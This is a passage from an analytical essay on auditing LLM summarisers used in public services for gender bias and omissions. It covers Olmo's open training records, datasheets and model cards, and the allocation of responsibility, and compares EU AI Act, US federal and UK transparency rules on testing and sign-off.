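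If the gap remained, the auditor could run the same test on checkpoints from successive stages of fine-tuning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the woman's summary omits an important need more often than the man's by 1 percentage point after the first stage, and by 8 points both after preference tuning and in the final model. That pattern would suggest that the preference data widened the gap. The auditor could look for pairs in which the preferred answer plays down a woman's difficulties, and check whether the 100-token limit had removed pairs in which the preferred answer was fuller. They could then repeat the preference tuning with different data. Fine-tuning took about nine of the 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so this would take far less time than starting again.

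The table lists the records needed at each step, and who has them.

| Record | What it helps to establish | If the model is Olmo 3.1 | If the model is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and source | What the tool got wrong | Council or vendor, if stored | Council or vendor, if stored |
| Tool and prompt version | Whether the prompt caused it | Vendor | Vendor |
| Model version | Whether the fault can be reproduced | Public | Name often known, but the developer may withdraw the model |
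| Training run | The stage at which the fault appeared | Public code, logs and checkpoints | Developer |
| Dataset version | The examples that may have caused it | Public | Developer |
| Filter or annotation instruction | Why those examples were there | Largely public | Developer |
| Approval | Who accepted the choice, and on what evidence | Evidence partly public, approver not named | Developer, if recorded |
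| Person | Who made the choice | Names listed by group | Developer, if recorded |

An open model doesn't help with the first two records. If the Home Office switched its asylum summariser to OLMo, it could still refuse to release the prompt.

Models with closed training data helped to produce some of Olmo's public training data. For many preference pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged other pairs, and Google's Gemma helped to filter personal data out of the scientific documents. If Qwen's answers understated women's needs, Olmo could have learned to do the same, as Gemini did from its teacher model. The auditor could see every answer that Qwen wrote but not the data Qwen was trained on.

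With a closed model, an outside auditor can still measure the gap, change the prompt and compare the model with others. This is enough to decide whether to stop using the tool. Finding the cause in the training data requires the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it.

### Datasheets and model cards

Few auditors have time to search trillions of tokens, so they also need documents that summarise what the developer did. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators answer standard questions about why it exists, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. For the summariser, a useful datasheet would state whether the preference data included summaries of people's needs, who or what chose the better summaries, and under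 what instructions.

A model card does the same for a finished model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, asking developers to state a model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups. A card for the summariser could give separate rates of important omissions for women's and men's versions of the same records, because a single accuracy score would hide any difference between them.

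The value of both documents depends on the work behind them. A developer that never ran a gender-swap test has no result to put on the card, and a buyer may be unable to check the published results. Olmo's documentation is more convincing than most because outsiders can rerun much of the work. Datasheets tend to name the team that created a dataset but not the person who approved a particular filter. EU law now requires some documentation, but a document can satisfy a legal requirement without recording who made a decision or why.

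### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. The summariser is a good example. One person chose the examples of good text, others set the length limit, Alibaba trained the model that wrote the preferred answers, the vendor wrote the prompt, and the council bought the tool. Each could reasonably have thought that someone else would test how the tool described women.

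Holding the person at the top responsible gives senior managers a reason to insist on testing, but it can punish someone who had no realistic way of knowing about a fault. Blaming the organisation as a whole instead may leave everyone inside it free to carry on as before. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a real choice. This is fairer, but it depends on records that few developers publish.

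Nissenbaum's proposals include strict liability, under which the producer of faulty software pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. The person harmed would then not need to trace the fault to a particular filter, but a court would still have to decide whether the producer was Ai2, the vendor or the council. A small non-profit that gives its models away might also stop doing so if it had to pay for every misuse.

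Publishing engineers' names could put them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little control over. An engineer's choice may be sensible for a general chatbot and become harmful only when a vendor combines it with a bad prompt. Public blame can also lead to harassment and give people a reason to write less down. Naming engineers would be particularly unfair to Ai2's staff, whose names are public because their employer is unusually open, while people who made similar choices for closed models remain anonymous.

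But complete anonymity makes it too easy for managers to ignore warnings. A reasonable compromise is to publish which office approved each important training choice and on what evidence, details that were missing from OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o release. The developer would keep the name of the person who approved the choice on file for an investigator or court. The entry for Olmo's length limit could be very short, listing the 100-token rule, the tests behind it, any concerns about omissions, and the office that approved it.

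## Rules in the EU, the US and the UK on testing before use and on who is answerable

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some tools to keep many of the records an auditor of Olmo would want. It became law in 2024, but its main duties for summarisers don't start until December 2027. In the US, a 2025 White House memorandum already requires federal agencies to test their riskiest AI tools before use. The UK has no such general duty, but its government bodies must publish a standard description of certain tools, including how well they perform.

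### When the EU treats a summariser as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties on testing and records apply only to "high-risk" systems. A tool can be high-risk because it is a product that needs outside certification, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes helping public authorities examine asylum claims, evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and helping judges research and interpret facts and law.

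A council's care summariser could therefore count as high-risk if its purpose is to help decide who is eligible for care. A legal research tool would count if its maker intended it for judges, but not if it were only for law firms. AI note-takers for doctors aren't on the list, so they would normally be high-risk only as medical devices.

Article 6(3) exempts a tool on the list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that profiles people can't use the exemption. The provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. In the Act, the provider is whoever puts the tool on the market or into service under its own name. This is usually the vendor, but a ministry that builds its own summariser is both provider and deployer.

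The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. Human review of the output doesn't take a tool off the Annex III list, and a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring it. The main defence that Ontario's minister and the Home Office gave for their tools would therefore not be enough in the EU.

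### The arguments over an interview summariser

The Home Office is outside the EU, but an EU country could build a similar tool for asylum interviews. The strongest evidence for exempting it from the high-risk duties is an almost identical example in the draft guidelines, which class a tool that produces "neutral summaries for the file" as preparatory, provided it doesn't suggest outcomes or next steps. Such a tool doesn't assess whether the claimant is telling the truth, and the caseworker still has the full transcript. Applying every high-risk duty could also delay a tool that shortens the wait for a decision.

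The main argument against the exemption is that a summariser can't be neutral in the way the other exempt tools must be. A tool that organises a case file qualifies only if it works "without ranking materials by importance or omitting any items". A tool that extracts travel data from a phone must present all the data without prioritising any of it. But a summariser that reduces 50 pages to one has to leave out nearly everything and treat some facts as more important than others.

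The Act describes preparatory work as having a very low possible effect on the later assessment. This is hard to reconcile with a summary that could leave out a claimant's second arrest. The European Commission also tells providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly, and it considers a tool that prioritises issues in a live case to materially influence the decision.

Under the draft, a summariser loses the exemption by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". Taken literally, this would deny the exemption to any LLM that sometimes invents a fact. However, classification depends on a tool's intended purpose, and no provider intends its tool to hallucinate, so a provider would probably argue that the sentence covers only tools designed to add material.

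The prompt can also affect whether the tool is exempt. If the prompt tells the tool to sort the interview under headings taken from the legal definition of a refugee, the tool may be linking the claimant's statements to the law, and it would then lose the exemption.

The case against the exemption is stronger on substance. The cockpit experiment showed that people can miss what an aid leaves out even when the correct information is in front of them. But a provider could cite an example that describes its product, and would have a good chance of succeeding if the final guidelines keep that example. A better rule would exempt a summariser only if its provider had shown in tests on realistic interviews that it rarely omits a fact that matters to the claim.

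The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't law, but regulators are likely to start from them.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply to an exempt tool. Its provider must still write an assessment stating the tool's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption applies and why, and why the tool doesn't profile people. The assessment doesn't have to include an error rate. The provider must also register the tool in an EU database, but entries for asylum tools go into a section that the public can't see. Regulators can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to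 avoid the rules.

### Duties for high-risk tools

The provider of a high-risk tool has to test it before it goes on the market or into service, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This is sensible, since a provider that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. But the Act lets the provider choose the measures, so a tool that often omits important facts could still pass if the only threshold is for hallucinations.

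Article 10 covers the data used to train and test the tool. The provider must document and manage its design choices, the data's origin, how it labelled and cleaned the data, and its assumptions. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the tool will be used. For an asylum summariser, that should mean interviews held through interpreters, in roughly the mix of languages that caseworkers see.

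The technical documentation is a larger file that regulators can inspect. It describes the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the tool is meant to optimise, and how the provider tested it. It also includes test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. If such a tool used Olmo's 100-token limit on differences in answer length, the file should explain that choice. Datasheets and model cards could supply part of this material. The provider has to keep the file for ten years.

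High-risk tools must also record events automatically while in use, so that someone can later investigate a fault. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but an asylum appeal can easily take longer. The Act also doesn't explicitly require a summariser's log to contain each summary and the version of the prompt, which an investigator would need first.

The provider has to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who sets a caseworker a quota that leaves no time to read transcripts would struggle to claim that the caseworker had that support. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to help make decisions about them,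 which the Home Office doesn't do for asylum claimants.

The provider's quality management system must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Someone then signs a declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the tool meets the Act's requirements. It includes the signatory's name and position and the organisation they signed for. By issuing the declaration, the provider accepts responsibility for compliance. This is clearer than OpenAI's "we decided to launch the model", but the signature covers the whole tool, so identifying who chose a particular filter or reward signal would depend on the provider's internal records.

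For most tools on the Annex III list, including summarisers, the provider checks its own compliance. Only certain biometric tools need an outside body.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, have separate duties, including publishing a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the Commission. The template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual documents. A publisher may be able to use the summary to find out whether a developer used its website, but it would rarely help an auditor who suspected that a few thousand preference pairs had led a model to understate women's needs.

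### How the dates moved

The European Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for tools listed in Annex III were due to start.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Training summary, new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
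| Training summary, models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties, tools on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties, older tools for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but many of the tools that matter most here might not have to comply until 2030. A tool now counts as older if it enters service before 2 December 2027. A ministry could therefore launch a high-risk asylum summariser in November 2027 and not have to comply until August 2030, unless someone significantly changed its design. This gives the ministry a reason to launch early and then put off improvements.

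The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, which would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive. The Commission contributed to the problem by delivering its guidelines on high-risk AI late. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they were due on 2 February 2026 and that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The delay has a reasonable justification, since a provider can't easily show that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. But authorities can use summarisers in the meantime, and they can test them without a finished EU standard, for example by comparing 200 summaries with their sources.

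Other EU amendments now allow providers and deployers of any AI tool, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or religion to look for bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, so they would often have to try a counterfactual test on invented interviews first. The amendments do not require most of these organisations to look for bias.

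The amendments also make it easier to enforce cooperation between companies. A developer that supplies a model for a high-risk tool must agree in writing what information and technical access the tool's provider will get, and can now be fined for failing to do so. But providers of exempt tools no longer have to summarise in the EU database why they consider their tools exempt.

### US agencies: testing, a signature and waivers

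The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets rules for the government's own use of AI. It dates from 3 April 2025 and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the earlier memorandum also required risk assessments and had a waiver process. M-25-21 pushes agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

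A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Under the memorandum, some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including risk assessments in asylum cases, medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits.

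A summary of an asylum interview might not trigger the US safeguards. An agency could argue that the caseworker's principal basis is the transcript and that a summary isn't a risk assessment. That argument fails if caseworkers rely on the summary in practice, but the agency would need evidence of how they work to know whether they do. Translation is on the presumed list when it directly informs a decision. Translating an asylum interview could therefore trigger the safeguards in the US, while the EU's draft guidelines would exempt the translation tool.

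For a high-impact use, the agency must test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If it can't see the model or the data, it can query the tool and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. Querying the tool is much safer. Ontario gave vendors the test data, and could not tell how many times a vendor had run each recording.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers:

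- the tool's purpose and expected benefits, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including unlawful discrimination
- the costs, and when the agency will reassess the tool
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop it
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

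That person must receive the reviewer's comments, so they can't later claim they weren't told about a problem the reviewer raised. This is the feature most lacking in OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o release. However, the memorandum directs agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. If that official is a junior manager who can't realistically refuse, the signature could create another moral crumple zone.

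Only the agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't.

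Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible. The memorandum doesn't limit how long a pilot can run or how many cases it can cover, so a pilot could affect many people before the full rules apply. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the safeguards. They must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply, unless they have a waiver.

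### What "unbiased" means in US contracts

In a second set of US rules, "bias" has a different meaning. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires LLMs that agencies buy to follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which covers factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology.

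The budget office's memorandum M-26-04, of December 2025, requires agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply basic documentation, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that breaches these terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for its model's removal.

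A model can meet the neutrality principle and still treat groups of people unequally. In Rickman's test, Gemma left out more of women's health problems than men's, but nothing suggests that Google had built an ideological judgement into it. A test for political slant, like the one in the 1.9-billion-point audit, would check whether the model describes left-wing and right-wing politicians even-handedly. It would probably have missed the difference between Mrs Smith's summary and Mr Smith's.

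The truth-seeking principle is more useful here, because a summary that omits a woman's diagnosis is less accurate, and a vendor could defend correcting the gap on that ground. But the order also criticises manipulating how models represent race and sex, so a cautious vendor might avoid looking for gaps it would then have to correct. Agencies could prevent this by stating in the contract that tests for equal accuracy are welcome. They need evidence from such tests anyway for high-impact uses, because M-25-21 requires them to consider unlawful discrimination.

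### The UK's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing a tool to the public. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024, and many of the public bodies attached to them must also use it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The requirement comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament.

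A record begins with a short description in plain English. A longer part covers who owns the tool, how staff use its output, what training they get, how people can appeal, which model and data the tool uses, how well it performs, and what risks the organisation has identified. The record names a senior responsible owner, normally by job title, so that outsiders know which office to question without an individual being exposed to abuse.

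The standard requires an organisation to describe its testing but doesn't require a particular test or set a pass mark. An organisation can leave out details for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, and in some cases can withhold a whole record. Nobody has to verify the performance figures independently, and the standard has no penalty for a missing record. The Home Office's asylum tools are in full use but absent from the register.

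In 2026, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a public body sponsored by the Home Office, published a record for a tool that summarises referrals. The DBS publication *The legal duty to refer to DBS* explains that the service manages the lists of people barred from certain work with children and adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Employers have a legal duty to refer someone to the DBS when particular conditions are met.

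If one of these summaries leaves out an earlier complaint, a dangerous person may keep working with children, and if it leaves out a witness who contradicts the allegation, an innocent care worker may lose their career. A reader of the record should therefore check how often each kind of omission occurred and how many referrals the testers used. Even if a test of 50 referrals found no serious omissions, the true rate could still be about 6%.

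The entry on human review also needs careful reading, because a statement that caseworkers make the final decision doesn't show whether they read the whole referral. An organisation that has tested this by planting errors could include the result in the same entry.

The UK's strongest duty to test for bias comes from equality law, which requires public authorities to consider how their actions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The vendor kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. A council that relies on a vendor's assurance that its summariser is unbiased could face a similar challenge.

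### Who tests, who signs and what happens on failure

| | EU, high-risk tools | US federal agencies, high-impact tools | UK, tools covered by the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests before use | The provider | The agency, sometimes through the vendor | No test required by the standard |
| Who signs | A named person, for the provider | The official who accepts the risk | Nobody, but the record gives the responsible owner's role |
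| What the public sees | For most tools, a database entry with the declaration and the instructions for use | A yearly list of AI uses, and summaries of waivers | The record, apart from exempt details |
| What happens on failure | Correction, withdrawal or fines | The agency must stop using the tool | No penalty under the standard |

The EU has the most detailed duties, but the public will not see much of the resulting information in asylum cases because the database entries for asylum tools are secret. The entry for a benefits tool will be public and will include the instructions for use, in which the provider must state the tool's accuracy. Each EU country also decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a ministry that builds a poor summariser might face only an order to fix it or stop using it.

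Cost is the most common objection to rules like these. The European Union partly accepted this objection, acknowledging that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies simplify their technical documentation, and the amendments extend this to somewhat larger companies. Some allowance for size is reasonable, because a start-up with ten staff can't maintain as much documentation as Microsoft.

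Testing need not be the main expense. Home Office caseworkers took about 72 minutes per asylum transcript without a summary. If two experts each spent that long on each of 181 transcripts, they would need about 430 hours in total, less than 2% of the 24,000 hours that the tool might save on the backlog of late 2025. If money is short, cutting the number of documents would make more sense than cutting the number of transcripts.

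The more serious objection is that organisations will produce the right documents without improving their tools. Ontario's vendors did this when they attested that their note-takers were comprehensive. None of the three sets of rules specifies how many important omissions are acceptable. An EU provider could therefore record a high pass rate by using the Home Office's marking form, under which a missing fact alone can't fail a summary.

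Paperwork still has some value. Ontario's auditors could count the errors only because the evaluators had written them down, and a signed statement gives a court or regulator something to check. But all three governments could ask for more useful documents without making them longer. A single page, short enough for the official who signs for the risk to read in five minutes, could give the number of cases tested, the serious hallucinations and omissions found, the results for each group, and who did the grading.
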